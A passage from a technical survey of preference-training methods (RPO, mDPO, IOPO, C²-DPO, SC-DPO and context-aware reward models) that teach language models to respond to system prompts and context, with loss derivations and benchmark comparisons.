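| Mention memory cells | Do not mention memory cells | Mention memory cells |
| End with a question | Do not end with a question | Do not end with a question |

The two prompts differ only in the requirements on which responses A and B differ. Neither response ends with a question, so both prompts contain the same reversed requirement. In the resulting mirrored pair, the label depends on the first two requirements.

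RPO also makes a small change to the loss. If $g$ is the number of requirements on which the two responses differ, the loss on a pair is

$$-\log \sigma(m - \gamma g)$$

With the main setting of $\gamma = 0.05$ and two differing requirements, the loss equals the ordinary DPO loss at a margin 0.1 lower. Pairs with more differing requirements therefore need a larger margin to reach the same loss.

Huang and colleagues sampled the responses from Llama-3.1 8B and had GPT-4o-mini judge each requirement separately. They tested the trained models on SysBench, which has 500 five-turn conversations with system prompts, and on Multi-IF, which adds requirements over three turns. The table gives average scores out of 100.

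| Model | SysBench, DPO | SysBench, RPO | Multi-IF, DPO | Multi-IF, RPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1 8B | 62.5 | 67.1 | 66.7 | 69.2 |
| Llama-3.1 70B | 70.6 | 77.8 | 75.9 | 78.2 |
| Qwen-2.5 7B | 59.5 | 63.1 | 63.1 | 66.3 |
| Qwen-2.5 72B | 75.8 | 77.0 | 76.1 | 78.4 |

For Llama-3.1 8B, RPO beat DPO by 4.6 points on SysBench and 2.5 on Multi-IF. Ordinary DPO already improved on the untrained model's SysBench score of 52.1. The DPO labels depended on the requirements in the prompt, unlike those in Gallego's safety baseline, and the model learned to follow such requirements better. On Multi-IF, which is less like the training data, DPO raised the score only from 66.6 to 66.7.

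Part of RPO's advantage comes from the extra term in the loss. With $\gamma = 0$, RPO uses the ordinary DPO loss, and the 8-billion-parameter Llama model scored 65.5 on SysBench and 68.1 on Multi-IF. The new data alone therefore account for 2.9 of the 4.6 points gained on SysBench and 1.5 of the 2.5 gained on Multi-IF.

### How much of the gain comes from mirroring

The main RPO comparison is also uneven in size, with about 5,000 pairs for DPO and 20,000 for RPO. (The paper's text gives the two sizes the other way round, but its results match this order.) Huang and colleagues therefore repeated the SysBench test with equal numbers. The averages of their three SysBench measures are:

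| Training examples | DPO | RPO | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 62.5 | 66.2 | 3.7 |
| 15,000 | 63.0 | 65.1 | 2.1 |
| 20,000 | 62.5 | 67.1 | 4.6 |

RPO did better at every size, so its advantage doesn't come from having more examples. This is the closest these studies come to comparing mirrored and unmirrored data of equal size, but RPO also differs in three other ways that could each help without mirroring. Its chosen responses satisfy every requirement, its pairs differ on more requirements, and its loss has the extra term.

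The smaller RPO sets may not have contained many mirrored pairs. If Huang and colleagues cut the data from 20,000 examples to 5,000 at random, about three quarters of the remaining examples would have lost their mirrored counterpart. The model still scored 66.2. Perhaps a model does not need to see the same pair in both contexts, as long as no general quality of the responses predicts the label across the dataset.

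Lee, Park and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning to Thousands of Preferences via System Message Generalization*, built a large dataset with that property, the Multifaceted Collection. They took about 66,000 questions and had GPT-4 Turbo write three system prompts for each. Each prompt combines preferences about style, the user's background knowledge, the kind of information wanted and harmlessness. GPT-4 Turbo then wrote a response to suit each prompt, for a total of 197,000.

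Preference training used one of the three system prompts for each question. The chosen response was written for that prompt, and the rejected response was written for one of the other two. Each pair appears in only one context, so the pairs are not mirrored. But the same teacher wrote both responses, and both were intended to be excellent, so a policy would gain little from learning to favour good writing in general and has to match the response to the system prompt.

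Lee and colleagues trained Mistral 7B on this data and called the result Janus. GPT-4 Turbo scored its responses from 1 to 5 on questions with new system prompts:

| Model | Average score |
|---|---|
| Mistral 7B Instruct (comparison) | 3.93 |
| Janus, supervised fine-tuning on a third of the responses | 4.14 |
| Janus, supervised fine-tuning on all the responses | 4.17 |
| The 4.14 model after DPO on the preference pairs | 4.24 |

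Most of the improvement over the pretrained model, which scored 2.23, came from supervised fine-tuning, and DPO added 0.10 points. Fine-tuning on the same kind of tailored responses without their system prompts gave 4.01 instead of 4.17, which shows the value of stating the context. Lee and colleagues did not run this ablation for DPO.

These scores are a rough measure of context use. When Lee and colleagues removed the system prompts at test time, Janus's scores dropped only slightly, even though the scoring rubrics were written for those prompts. They present this as robustness, but it also means that a good general answer earns most of the marks, so a small rise in the score could come from better writing rather than better use of context.

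Evidence from reward models suggests that reversal itself matters. Pitis and colleagues fine-tuned copies of the same reward model, Mistral RM, on different mixtures and tested them on system prompts from Multifaceted Bench. The starting model chose correctly 67.9% of the time. A copy trained on 40,000 examples from a dataset whose criteria rarely change which response is better chose correctly 64.1% of the time. A copy trained on about 34,000 examples, including 20,000 from their reversal dataset, did so 78.7% of the time. Adding criteria to the training prompts did not help on this test when general quality usually predicted the same label.

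The two mixtures also differ in other ways, such as the subjects and the style of the criteria. Pitis and colleagues trained on only one example, picked at random, from each mirrored pair of criteria and one from each pair of scenarios. These two examples share the same two responses, so their labels would have been opposite in about half of the cases. In the rest, the same response was preferred both times. The improvement evidently did not require full mirroring.

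None of these studies isolates the effect of mirroring. An experiment could do so by training one model on 1,000 pairs of responses, each used in two contexts that reverse the preference, and another on 2,000 pairs, each used in one context. The contexts, difficulty and general quality of the responses would need to be matched. If the two models performed equally well, developers could collect a wider variety of responses instead of mirroring pairs.

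### Pairs that are too easy

Even with mirrored pairs, the model can learn a crude rule for using the context. Response B is longer than A. If every immunologist in the data gets the longer response, "longer for immunologists" fits the labels as well as "more technical for immunologists" does. A developer could break the link with a second mirrored pair in which the plain response is the long one:

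- **Response C (long and plain):** Your body remembers germs it has met before. A vaccine lets it meet a harmless piece of one, so that if the real germ ever arrives, your body already knows how to fight it.
- **Response D (short and technical):** Antigen exposure primes memory B and T cells.

The preferred response is now C for the child and D for the immunologist. Length no longer predicts the label in either context, but the developer had to recognise length as a possible cue first. Other cues, such as semicolons or an opening phrase the teacher model often uses, are easier to miss.

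Pitis and colleagues accepted fairly easy choices to get clear labels, but they took some precautions. They told GPT-4 Turbo to pick criteria from different categories out of a list of 40, and not direct opposites such as "concise" and "detailed", and they required both responses to be of high quality.

Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Criterion-Activated Preference Synthesis*, propose a way to check what a model learns from a training pair. They start with a criterion, such as citing primary sources, then generate questions where it should matter, with 20 responses to each question. A language model scores every response twice, once for how well it meets the criterion and once for overall quality, without seeing the criterion the second time.

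Their first filter compares the responses that meet the criterion with those that violate it. It keeps a question only if the average gap in overall quality is between 0.5 and 2 standard deviations. A smaller gap suggests that the criterion is irrelevant to the question, and a larger one often means that the bad responses fail in some trivial way, for instance by being in the wrong language. The second filter works on single pairs. If $\Delta_A$ is the gap in the criterion score and $\Delta_B$ the gap in overall quality, the pair needs a ratio of at least 0.6:

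$$\mathrm{AR} = \frac{\Delta_A}{\max(\Delta_A, \Delta_B)}$$

A pair with gaps of 4 and 2 has a ratio of 1 and is kept. A pair with gaps of 2 and 4 has a ratio of 0.5, which suggests that most of the difference lies elsewhere, so it is discarded. These ratios leave out a tiny constant that the published formula adds to the denominator.

Wang, Lu and colleagues then leave the criterion out of the DPO prompt. Their method makes it clearer what a label rewards, but it does not teach the model to apply a criterion on request. It also excludes reversals, because the chosen response must have the higher overall quality score as well. If response A scores higher than response B, the reversed pair with B chosen would fail the filter.

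The filters seem to select useful pairs. On IFBench, a test of precise instructions in the user's message, Qwen3-8B scored 25.7% before training, 32.3% after DPO on 35,000 human-labelled pairs, and 35.0% after DPO on 20,000 filtered synthetic pairs. It scored 28.7% after DPO on synthetic pairs with both filters removed. Each score after training comes from a single run.

Mirrored pairs would need a different rule for the same two scores. The judge without the context should rate A and B about equally, and the judge with it should favour A for the child and B for the immunologist. A large gap between the ratings given without the context would indicate that one response is better regardless of context.

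However, harder pairs do not always improve results. Huang and colleagues compared three sets of 5,000 pairs and got their worst results from pairs whose responses differed on a single requirement. Training on pairs that differed on two requirements worked about as well on SysBench as training on pairs that differed on three or more. Huang and colleagues attribute the worst results to mistakes by the judge, since one mistake is enough to reverse the label when only one requirement separates the responses.

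### Who writes the contexts, and what it costs

When two contexts are exact opposites and both responses already exist, mirroring takes almost no extra work. Gallego only had to write a second system prompt. The Multifaceted Collection could also supply mirrored pairs without any new text. Its three responses per question make three pairs, each usable in both directions. Lee and colleagues could therefore have had six examples per question, or about 394,000 in total, instead of the 66,000 they used.

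Many contexts have no opposite. Huang and colleagues inspected 500 automatic reversals and judged 8.4% unacceptable and another 2.4% impossible. In one bad reversal, "end with an exclamation mark" became "end with a period", but a response that ends with a question mark satisfies neither. If errors are independent, a prompt with three reversed requirements has a 29% chance of containing at least one unacceptable or impossible reversal.

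One requirement that they found impossible to reverse is that the audience is high school girls. The vaccine contexts have the same difficulty. "The reader is not ten years old" does not make B the right answer, because the reader could be an adult who knows no biology. For contexts like these, someone has to invent a second reader and check that the preference reverses. Pitis and colleagues began with 42,000 questions and had about 11,000 left after GPT-4 Turbo generated and filtered criteria and scenarios for them.

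Filtering can also be expensive. To get about 2,000 pairs for their medical data, Wang, Lu and colleagues generated 896,320 responses and made 5.4 million calls to the automatic judge, or around 2,700 for each pair they kept. They estimate that this cost $1,600 to $1,900, a little under a dollar per pair, which is cheap compared with paying doctors.

Training data can't cover every combination of user preferences. Ten yes-or-no preferences make 1,024 possible contexts, and asking 1,000 questions in each would take over a million prompts. A developer can only train on a sample of the combinations and hope that the model learns to combine preferences. Gallego's twelve style prompts vary one rubric at a time, and he leaves combinations to future work. Huang and colleagues' prompts each contain several requirements, based on descriptions of real custom chatbots.

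Nearly all of this data also depends on a teacher model's idea of what people want. In Gallego's style experiment, the teachers wrote both responses and both system prompts. In Lee and colleagues' work, GPT-4 Turbo wrote the preferences, system prompts and responses, and then served as a judge, although people also compared some of the outputs. RPO depends less on its teacher, because the responses come from the model in training and most requirements are easy to check. The reader contexts depend on the teacher most. If GPT-4 Turbo is wrong about how to explain vaccines to a ten-year-old, mirrored pairs will teach the policy to repeat that mistake whenever the prompt names a child.

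## Can a different loss make the model attend to the context?

DPO compares two responses in one context. Several newer methods add a comparison between contexts, so that a policy cannot minimise the loss while treating them all alike. To write these losses briefly, let $\hat r(c, y)$ be the implicit reward of response $y$ in context $c$, for a fixed question $x$:

$$\hat r(c,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x, c)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x, c)}$$

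### Contrasting two images for one response

Wang and colleagues, who found that DPO gave similar scores with and without images, proposed a loss called mDPO. It keeps the chosen response and changes the image. If $c$ is the original image and $c'$ is a random crop of less than 20% of it, the added term is

$$-\log \sigma\big(\hat r(c, y_w) - \hat r(c', y_w)\big)$$

If preference training has changed the probability of the response by the same factor for the original image and the crop, the difference is zero and the term stays at 0.693. The term falls only if the factor is larger for the original image.

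mDPO also includes an anchor, which counteracts likelihood displacement:

$$-\log \sigma\big(\hat r(c, y_w) - \delta\big)$$

With $\delta = 0$, the main setting, this term is 0.693 when the chosen response has its original probability, 1.31 when its implicit reward is −1, and 0.31 when it is +1. The anchor penalises a negative reward more than a positive one but does not guarantee a positive reward, although Wang and colleagues describe it as forcing the reward to be positive. The full loss is the sum of the DPO loss, the image term and the anchor.

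The mDPO paper compares DPO and mDPO by training Bunny and LLaVA on the same 10,000 pairs with each method. In the table, AMBER coverage is the percentage of objects in an image that the model's description mentions.

| Model and training | MMHalBench score | Object HalBench hallucination | AMBER hallucination | AMBER coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bunny 3B, DPO | 2.28 | 44.3% | 58.9% | 74.1% |
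| Bunny 3B, mDPO | 2.96 | 27.0% | 37.7% | 67.4% |
| LLaVA 7B, DPO | 2.14 | 49.0% | 34.5% | 55.1% |
| LLaVA 7B, mDPO | 2.39 | 35.7% | 24.5% | 52.4% |

Hallucination fell on both benchmarks for both models, but coverage also fell. A model that mentions fewer objects has fewer chances to invent one, so some of Bunny's improvement may come from saying less. Saying less cannot explain all of LLaVA's improvement, because mDPO reduced hallucination without reducing coverage below its level before any preference training. At that point, LLaVA covered 51.8% of objects and hallucinated in 34.7% of its AMBER responses.

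Bunny improved most on questions with a false premise about the image, where its score rose from 1.50 with DPO to 4.17. That category has only about a dozen questions, but the change is large and is what one would expect from a model that uses the image.

The image term and the anchor worked much better together than separately. Adding only the image term to DPO raised Bunny's MMHalBench score by 0.22, and adding only the anchor raised it by 0.08, but adding both raised it by 0.68. A likely reason is that the policy can lower the image term by making the response very improbable with the cropped image, even if the response also becomes less probable with the original. The anchor penalises making the response less probable with the original.

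The choice of rejected image also matters. Bunny's hallucination rate on Object HalBench was 27.0% when Wang and colleagues used a crop as the rejected image, and 40.7% when they used an unrelated image. Unrelated images are easy to distinguish from the right one, so the model can learn to reject them without attending to detail. The equivalent mistake with text would be to contrast the right system prompt with one about an unrelated subject.

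### The partition function across contexts

In DPO, the term $\beta \log Z$ cancels because both responses answer the same prompt. mDPO's image term compares two prompts, and the reward difference between them is

$$r(c,y) - r(c',y) = \hat r(c,y) - \hat r(c',y) + \beta\big[\log Z(c) - \log Z(c')\big]$$

The image term leaves out the last part. To see the effect, take the vaccine question with plain response A and technical response B. Suppose the immunologist scores every answer generously, the reference model gives A and B a probability of one half each, and $\beta = 1$.

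| | Reader is ten years old | Reader is an immunologist |
|---|---|---|
| Reward of A | 4 | 6 |
| Reward of B | 2 | 8 |
| $\beta \log Z$ | 3.43 | 7.43 |
| Implicit reward of A under the best policy | 0.57 | −1.43 |
| Implicit reward of B under the best policy | −1.43 | 0.57 |

A's reward is 2 points higher with the immunologist, but its implicit reward is 2 points lower, because the best policy shifts towards B for that reader. The 4-point gap between these two changes is the difference in $\beta \log Z$. If a developer collected scores from both readers and labelled the immunologist's context as the better one for A, the loss would train the policy in the wrong direction.

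mDPO does not collect such scores. Wang and colleagues simply assume that the chosen response should gain more probability with the full image than with a crop. That is a reasonable target for the policy's probabilities, whether or not it follows from a Bradley–Terry model of human preferences. The leftover term means that mDPO lacks the justification that DPO has, but the loss could still teach something useful.

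Deng, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Fine-Grained Visual Discrepancies*, take the problem more seriously. They argue that the leftover term shifts the decision boundary by an arbitrary amount for each example and so limits what the model can learn. Their method, IC-VCO, puts both images into one prompt and adds an instruction to answer from the first image or from the second. If $y$ describes the first image and $y'$ the second, the training pairs are:

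| Instruction in the prompt | Chosen | Rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Respond based on the first image | $y$ | $y'$ |
| Respond based on the second image | $y'$ | $y$ |

The chosen and rejected responses now share a prompt, so the partition function cancels. These are mirrored pairs with the ordinary DPO loss, and a short written instruction reverses the preference. Since users normally supply a single image, Deng and colleagues also train on single-image prompts. When the preference probability is higher with two images than with one and favours the right response, an additional term raises the single-image probability towards the two-image one.

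One experiment measured the effect of the mismatch by replacing DPO's comparison of responses with a comparison of images. The average score over five benchmarks was 1.97 points lower with one set of contrasting images and 0.56 points lower with another. However, this replacement also removes every direct comparison between a good and a bad response, which could lower the scores by itself.

Their main results suggest that the mismatch does limited harm when the loss also contains other terms. The table gives the average scores of models trained on images in which an editing model had changed one detail.

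| Training | LLaVA-NeXT-Interleave 7B | LLaVA-OneVision 7B |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 60.40 | 66.08 |
| mDPO | 62.02 | 66.24 |
| IC-VCO | 63.35 | 66.82 |

mDPO did better than DPO in spite of the leftover term, and it did so again with images generated from scratch. IC-VCO did better still, but without its anchor it scored only 61.15 on the first model. The anchor therefore accounts for much of its lead over DPO, which has no anchor.

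Joint preference optimisation, which appeared in the Findings of ACL in 2025, compares instruction–response pairs whose instructions may differ. It treats the instruction and the response as one text and compares their joint probabilities:

$$-\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(c_1, y_1)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(c_1, y_1)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(c_2, y_2)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(c_2, y_2)}\right)$$

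A joint distribution over instructions and responses has only one partition function, so it cancels. But each joint log ratio splits into two parts:

$$\log \frac{\pi_\theta(c, y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(c, y)} = \log \frac{\pi_\theta(c)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(c)} + \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid c)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid c)}$$

The policy can lower the loss by making the instruction $c_1$ more probable, which does not help users because they write their own instructions. Such comparisons also do not necessarily depend on context. If both the instruction and the response differ, a well-written answer to one instruction may beat a badly written answer to another, so general quality again predicts the label.

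### A difference of two margins

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *IOPO*, compare contexts in a way that avoids both problems. They take two instructions and two responses, where $y_1$ suits $c_1$ and $y_2$ suits $c_2$. Their loss compares the total reward of the two matched combinations with that of the two mismatched ones:

$$-\log \sigma\Big(\big[\hat r(c_1,y_1) + \hat r(c_2,y_2)\big] - \big[\hat r(c_1,y_2) + \hat r(c_2,y_1)\big]\Big)$$

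Each instruction appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so the partition functions cancel. The true rewards of $y_1$ and $y_2$ under $c_1$ both contain $\beta \log Z(c_1)$, and one reward is subtracted from the other. The $\beta \log Z(c_2)$ terms cancel in the same way.

Rearranging the terms gives a difference of two margins. If $m(c)$ is the margin of $y_1$ over $y_2$ in context $c$, the loss is

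$$-\log \sigma\big(m(c_1) - m(c_2)\big)$$

If the margins are written as $a + b$ and $a - b$, their difference is $2b$. The context-free part $a$ cancels, so the loss depends only on how strongly the context affects the preference. A policy that ignores the context has a loss of 0.693, however strongly it prefers one response in general.

But the loss doesn't limit $a$ either, because $a$ does not appear in it. A policy with $a = 3$ and $b = 1$ has margins of 4 and 2, so it prefers $y_1$ under both instructions. Its IOPO loss is only 0.127, whereas ordinary DPO on the two mirrored pairs would give it an average loss of 1.07. A low IOPO loss therefore shows that the margin changes with the instruction, but not that the preference reverses.

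Zhang and colleagues built their data from about 119,000 instructions with an average of 4.4 requirements each. A large model, Qwen2-72B-Instruct, added, removed or revised requirements until the existing response no longer complied. It then wrote a response to each new instruction, and Zhang and colleagues kept only the responses it rated fully compliant. For their DPO baseline, the same model instead wrote a deliberately worse response to the original instruction.

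One ablation in the IOPO paper helps separate the effect of the data from that of the loss. Removing the comparisons across instructions from IOPO left ordinary DPO on the mirrored pairs. The paper also tests the opposite, keeping only comparisons of one response under two instructions, as in mDPO's image term. The averages in the table give equal weight to eight scores from four benchmarks. One of these benchmarks, IFEval, tests requirements that a program can check.

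| Training | Qwen2-7B, average | Llama-3.1-8B, average | Qwen2-7B, IFEval | Llama-3.1-8B, IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58.5 | 61.3 | 51.6 | 74.3 |
| DPO, good against worse response | 63.9 | 69.5 | 52.7 | 71.5 |
| DPO on mirrored pairs | 65.2 | 70.6 | 56.7 | 77.9 |
| Comparisons across instructions only | 64.6 | 70.7 | 55.1 | 77.3 |
| IOPO | 66.7 | 72.0 | 59.9 | 78.2 |

Mirrored data and the IOPO loss each added between 1 and 1.5 points to the average. On IFEval, how much each contributed depended on the model. For Llama, switching to mirrored pairs raised the score by 6.4 points and the IOPO loss added only 0.3. For Qwen, mirrored pairs added 4.0 points and the loss added 3.2. These differences may partly be noise, but they suggest that a developer who already has mirrored pairs gets a modest but useful benefit from changing the loss.

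The fourth row is also relevant to the argument about partition functions. Comparisons of one response across two instructions leave $\beta[\log Z(c_1) - \log Z(c_2)]$ uncancelled, yet they worked about as well as DPO on the mirrored pairs. It may help that the leftover terms in the comparisons for $y_1$ and $y_2$ are equal in size and opposite in sign, so neither instruction gets a consistent advantage.

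It isn't obvious why IOPO should do better than DPO on mirrored pairs. If $a$ stays at zero, both losses push $b$ in the same direction, and IOPO's gradient shrinks sooner as $b$ grows. DPO may do worse because the two halves of a mirrored pair often land in different training batches, so one batch raises $a$ and a later one lowers it, which adds noise to training. IOPO puts all four combinations into the same update.

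The additional comparisons need more computing. IOPO used about twice the memory of DPO in Zhang and colleagues' tests, and training took 34 hours instead of 26. They also describe a cheaper version that uses three of the four combinations:

$$-\log \sigma\big(2\hat r(c_1,y_1) - \hat r(c_1,y_2) - \hat r(c_2,y_1)\big)$$

Here the true rewards add $\beta \log Z(c_1)$ twice and subtract it once, so the mismatch between contexts returns. Zhang and colleagues report that this version used about 1.5 times DPO's memory and performed only 0.48% worse on average than the full version.

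### When the same response should win in both contexts

Ko and colleagues also use a difference of two margins, but their second context is a degraded version of the first. In their main experiments, $c$ includes the image's caption and $c'$ does not. Their loss, C²-DPO, has three terms:

$$-\log \sigma\big(m(c)\big) \;-\; \lambda_c \log \sigma\big(m(c) - m(c')\big) \;-\; \lambda_u \log \sigma\big(m(c')\big)$$

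The first term is the ordinary DPO loss. The second term has the same form as IOPO's loss and raises the contextual preference gain (CPG), which is the difference $m(c) - m(c')$. The policy could raise CPG just by lowering the margin without the caption, so the third term applies DPO to the degraded context as well. The weights $\lambda_c$ and $\lambda_u$ are between 0.3 and 0.5.

Together, the terms train the policy towards the ordering

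$$m(c) > m(c') > 0$$

so the same response has to win in both contexts, by a wider margin in the full one. This suits context that supplies evidence. Suppose a leaflet explains that a vaccine needs two doses. An answer that mentions two doses is better than one that mentions a single dose whether or not the leaflet is in the prompt, and the policy should favour it more strongly when the leaflet is there.

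This loss does not suit an instruction that reverses the preference. If $c$ names the ten-year-old and $c'$ names the immunologist, the third term trains the policy to give the immunologist the plain answer. Removing the reader from the prompt causes a similar problem, because the third term would teach the policy to prefer the plain answer by default, even though the technical one may be best for an unspecified adult. To handle a reversal, a developer would have to swap the label in the third term, and the loss would then amount to DPO on mirrored pairs plus IOPO. Ko and colleagues did not test this.

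Earlier results showed that the CPG term alone does not reduce hallucination. The full ablation shows that the third term alone doesn't either. The table gives the percentage of responses with hallucinations.

| Terms added to DPO with captions | Qwen 2B, Object HalBench | LLaVA 7B, Object HalBench | Qwen 2B, AMBER | LLaVA 7B, AMBER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.5 | 5.9 | 17.5 | 14.9 |
| CPG term | 3.5 | 5.9 | 18.6 | 15.0 |
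| DPO without captions | 3.3 | 7.1 | 22.5 | 15.9 |
| Both | 1.6 | 4.8 | 16.1 | 13.8 |

Only the combination lowers any of the rates, and it lowers all four. This fits Ko and colleagues' explanation that the CPG term needs the third term to stop it from merely lowering the degraded margin.

The improvements are small, though. Wang and colleagues' version of Object HalBench has 300 test cases. On a test of that size, the drop from 2.5% to 1.6% would be about three responses. Ko and colleagues also chose the weights partly from results on Object HalBench, which makes the reported scores somewhat optimistic. With $\lambda_c$ at 0.1, hallucination was 4.1% for Qwen and 7.4% for LLaVA, higher than with no added terms.

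Two other results are more convincing. When half of the captions were masked at random during training, C²-DPO lowered Qwen's rate on Object HalBench from 13.0% to 8.4%. Ko and colleagues also added the same terms to RDPO, the variant that corrects for response length, and the AMBER rate fell from 38.7% to 29.0%.

It is less clear that these gains come from better use of the caption. Ko and colleagues also degraded the context by removing the image, adding noise to it, or substituting a caption from another example. The hallucination rate on Object HalBench was 1.6% or 1.7% in every case. On AMBER, removing the image or adding noise to it gave slightly more hallucination than DPO with captions, while both changes to the caption gave slightly less. If the loss worked mainly by teaching the model to read captions, the kind of degradation would probably matter more.

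The gains were small in Ko and colleagues' text-only experiment, which used an empty prompt as the degraded context in place of the user's question. On AlpacaEval 2, C²-DPO raised the length-corrected win rate from 24.1% to 25.9%, and the equivalent change to SimPO, which has no reference model, raised it from 33.5% to 34.1%. The CPG term trained the model to prefer the chosen response more strongly with the question than without it. The third term trained a context-free preference, because it taught the model to prefer that response even when there was no question.

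### When the rejected response is right in another context

In a mirrored pair, the rejected response is a good one. DPO still keeps lowering its probability relative to the chosen one, because with a fixed label the loss has no finite minimum. Training might then damage answers that are needed elsewhere.

*Generative Spatiotemporal Intent Sequence Recommendation via Implicit Reasoning in Amap* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2026) reports this problem in a planning system for Amap, Alibaba's map application. The system suggests a sequence of services, such as a ride to a hotel, a check-in reminder and nearby restaurants. To make the plans depend on the user's situation, the researchers created mirrored pairs that keep the user the same but change the time or location.

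Mirroring already gives some protection, since the plan that loses probability in one context gains it in the other. But it doesn't rule out likelihood displacement, in which both plans become less probable in both contexts. Wang, Dong and colleagues therefore add limits to the DPO loss. Let $r_+$ be the implicit reward of the plan that fits the context and $r_-$ that of the plan that does not. Their loss, SC-DPO, is

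$$-\log \sigma(g) + 5\max(0, -r_+)^2 + 10\max(0,\, 0.1 - g)^2 + 2\max(0,\, g - 0.2)^2 + 3h^2$$

$$g = r_+ - r_-, \qquad h = \tfrac{1}{2}(r_+ + r_-)$$

The second term is an anchor that penalises the policy if the matching plan becomes less probable than under the reference model. Unlike mDPO's anchor, it has no effect once the implicit reward is positive. The next two terms penalise a margin below 0.1 or above 0.2. The last term keeps the average of the two implicit rewards near zero, so that the policy can't widen the margin mainly by making the other context's plan less probable.

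Two policies with the same margin of 0.3 show how this works:

| State of the policy | $r_+$ | $r_-$ | DPO loss | SC-DPO loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matching plan more probable, other plan less | 0.15 | −0.15 | 0.554 | 0.574 |
| Both plans less probable | −0.20 | −0.50 | 0.554 | 1.142 |

DPO cannot tell these two states apart, while SC-DPO assigns a loss about twice as high to the second.

Wang, Dong and colleagues fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter model to write plans, then used it as the starting point to compare SC-DPO with plain DPO on the same mirrored pairs. GPT-4o scored from 1 to 5 how well each plan fitted the time, place and state of the user's orders. Accuracy is the percentage of plans whose first service matched the reference plan.

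| Training | Fit to context | Overall plan quality | Accuracy on first service |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning only | 3.69 | 3.62 | 62.6% |
| DPO on mirrored pairs | 3.60 | 3.51 | 62.1% |
| SC-DPO on mirrored pairs | 3.75 | 3.64 | 62.7% |

Plain DPO made the plans fit the context slightly worse, even though the labels depended only on the context, so mirrored pairs do not guarantee an improvement. SC-DPO avoided the drop in quality and produced a small gain, but a gain of 0.06 on a five-point scale, scored by another language model, is weak evidence. The comparison also tests all the limits together, so it doesn't show whether the anchor, the bounds on the margin or the centring term had the most effect.

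These results differ sharply from Gallego's, where training on mirrored pairs with the ordinary DPO loss made two models match their system prompt almost perfectly. The tasks are very different. In Gallego's safety experiment, the developer wants the uncensored answer to become almost impossible under the safe prompt, so a very large margin is an advantage. Amap's model already adapted to the user's situation after fine-tuning, and its plans are long structured outputs that training for a large margin could easily disrupt.

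The limits in SC-DPO also restrict how much it can correct. For a single pair, the loss is lowest at a margin of about 0.31. At $\beta = 0.2$, the value used for Amap, this multiplies the odds of the matching response over the other by about 4.6. If the reference model favoured the plain vaccine answer by 150 to 1 for an immunologist, the trained model would still favour it by about 32 to 1. A developer whose model starts out ignoring the context would need a much higher limit on the margin, which would increase the risk of damage to answers that are right for someone else.

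## What do context-aware reward models and adjustable objectives offer instead?

With mirrored pairs and modified losses, the policy has to learn from its own training pairs what each context requires. Other approaches store some of this information elsewhere, such as in a separate reward model, numerical weights, a record of the user's past choices, or add-ons that software switches on for a particular user. Many of them still use DPO or the Bradley–Terry loss at some stage, so they still need data in which context matters.

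### Guessing the context and judging within it

When a prompt leaves the context out, a reward model can go wrong in two ways. It can assume the wrong context, or it can misjudge the responses in the right one. Pitis and colleagues derive a bound that separates these errors. Let $\Delta_c$ be the true reward of response A minus that of response B in context $c$, and let $\hat\Delta_c$ be the model's estimate. If the real context is $c$ and the model assumes $\hat c$, then

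$$|\Delta_c - \hat\Delta_{\hat c}| \;\le\; |\Delta_c - \hat\Delta_c| + |\hat\Delta_c - \hat\Delta_{\hat c}|$$

The first term on the right is the error in judging within the correct context. The second is the change in the model's estimate caused by assuming the wrong context.

Suppose an immunologist asks the vaccine question without saying who she is. The true difference is −2, in favour of the technical answer. The model would estimate −1.5 if the prompt identified her, but it scores the answers as if for a child and estimates +1.8. Of the total error of 3.8, 0.5 would remain even with the correct reader, and 3.3 comes from using the wrong one. Naming the reader in the prompt would remove the 3.3.

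Often several contexts are plausible. If the true difference is an average over contexts, weighted by their probabilities $p(c \mid x)$, and the model uses its own probabilities $\hat p(c \mid x)$, its error is at most

$$\sum_c p(c \mid x)\,|\Delta_c - \hat\Delta_c| \;+\; \sum_c |\hat\Delta_c|\,|p(c \mid x) - \hat p(c \mid x)|$$

In the second sum, a wrong probability matters little for readers to whom the model considers A and B about equally good.

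The bound shows that a more detailed context moves difficulty from judging responses to finding the right context. It follows from the triangle inequality, so it does not prove that splitting the task makes a reward model more accurate. Without context, all the difficulty is in judging, whereas a context such as "the preferred response is A" makes judging trivial but is as hard to find as the original problem is to solve. Pitis and colleagues conjecture a smooth trade-off between these extremes. Their results fit this, since reward models did best with a criterion, worse with a scenario, and generally worse again with a profile used for every question. They suggest that developers could spend part of their annotation budget on writing down missing context instead of ranking more responses to ambiguous prompts.

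### A reward model trained on reversals

This plan works only if a reward model judges well when given the context. The table compares the accuracy of Mistral RM and the copy that Pitis and colleagues fine-tuned partly on their reversal data.

| Test | Mistral RM | Context-aware version |
|---|---|---|
| Reversal data, criteria | 86.7% | 98.5% |
| Reversal data, scenarios | 74.9% | 96.2% |
| Multifaceted Bench, system prompts | 67.9% | 78.7% |
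| User profiles | 70.7% | 80.3% |

The test criteria and scenarios came from the same process as the training data, so part of the gain in the first two rows probably comes from familiarity with the format. The rise of almost 11 points on another group's system prompts is better evidence of a general skill. Fine-tuning also raised the model's accuracy without context, from 81.8% to 83.8% on Reward Bench, a general test of reward models.

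The model still struggled with an instruction that conflicts with general quality. When the criterion asked for bad examples, the model agreed with the original human choices in Chatbot Arena 51.8% of the time, down from 64.8% before fine-tuning. A model that reversed all its default choices would have agreed about 23% of the time.

On Chatbot Arena, the context-aware model predicted 77.2% of human choices without any context. Accuracy rose only to 78.1% when GPT-4 suggested a context after reading the prompt and both responses, but to 90.9% when GPT-4 also saw which response the person had chosen. The 90.9% figure is too optimistic, because a context written with knowledge of the choice can reveal that choice. But the small gain when GPT-4 hadn't seen the choice suggests that inferring context is the harder step for real prompts.

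A record of earlier choices makes the guess easier. Pitis and colleagues had GPT-4 Turbo play five users with different profiles and choose between responses. GPT-4 Turbo then wrote a profile of each user from a sample of their choices, and the context-aware reward model used that profile to predict the user's choices on new questions.

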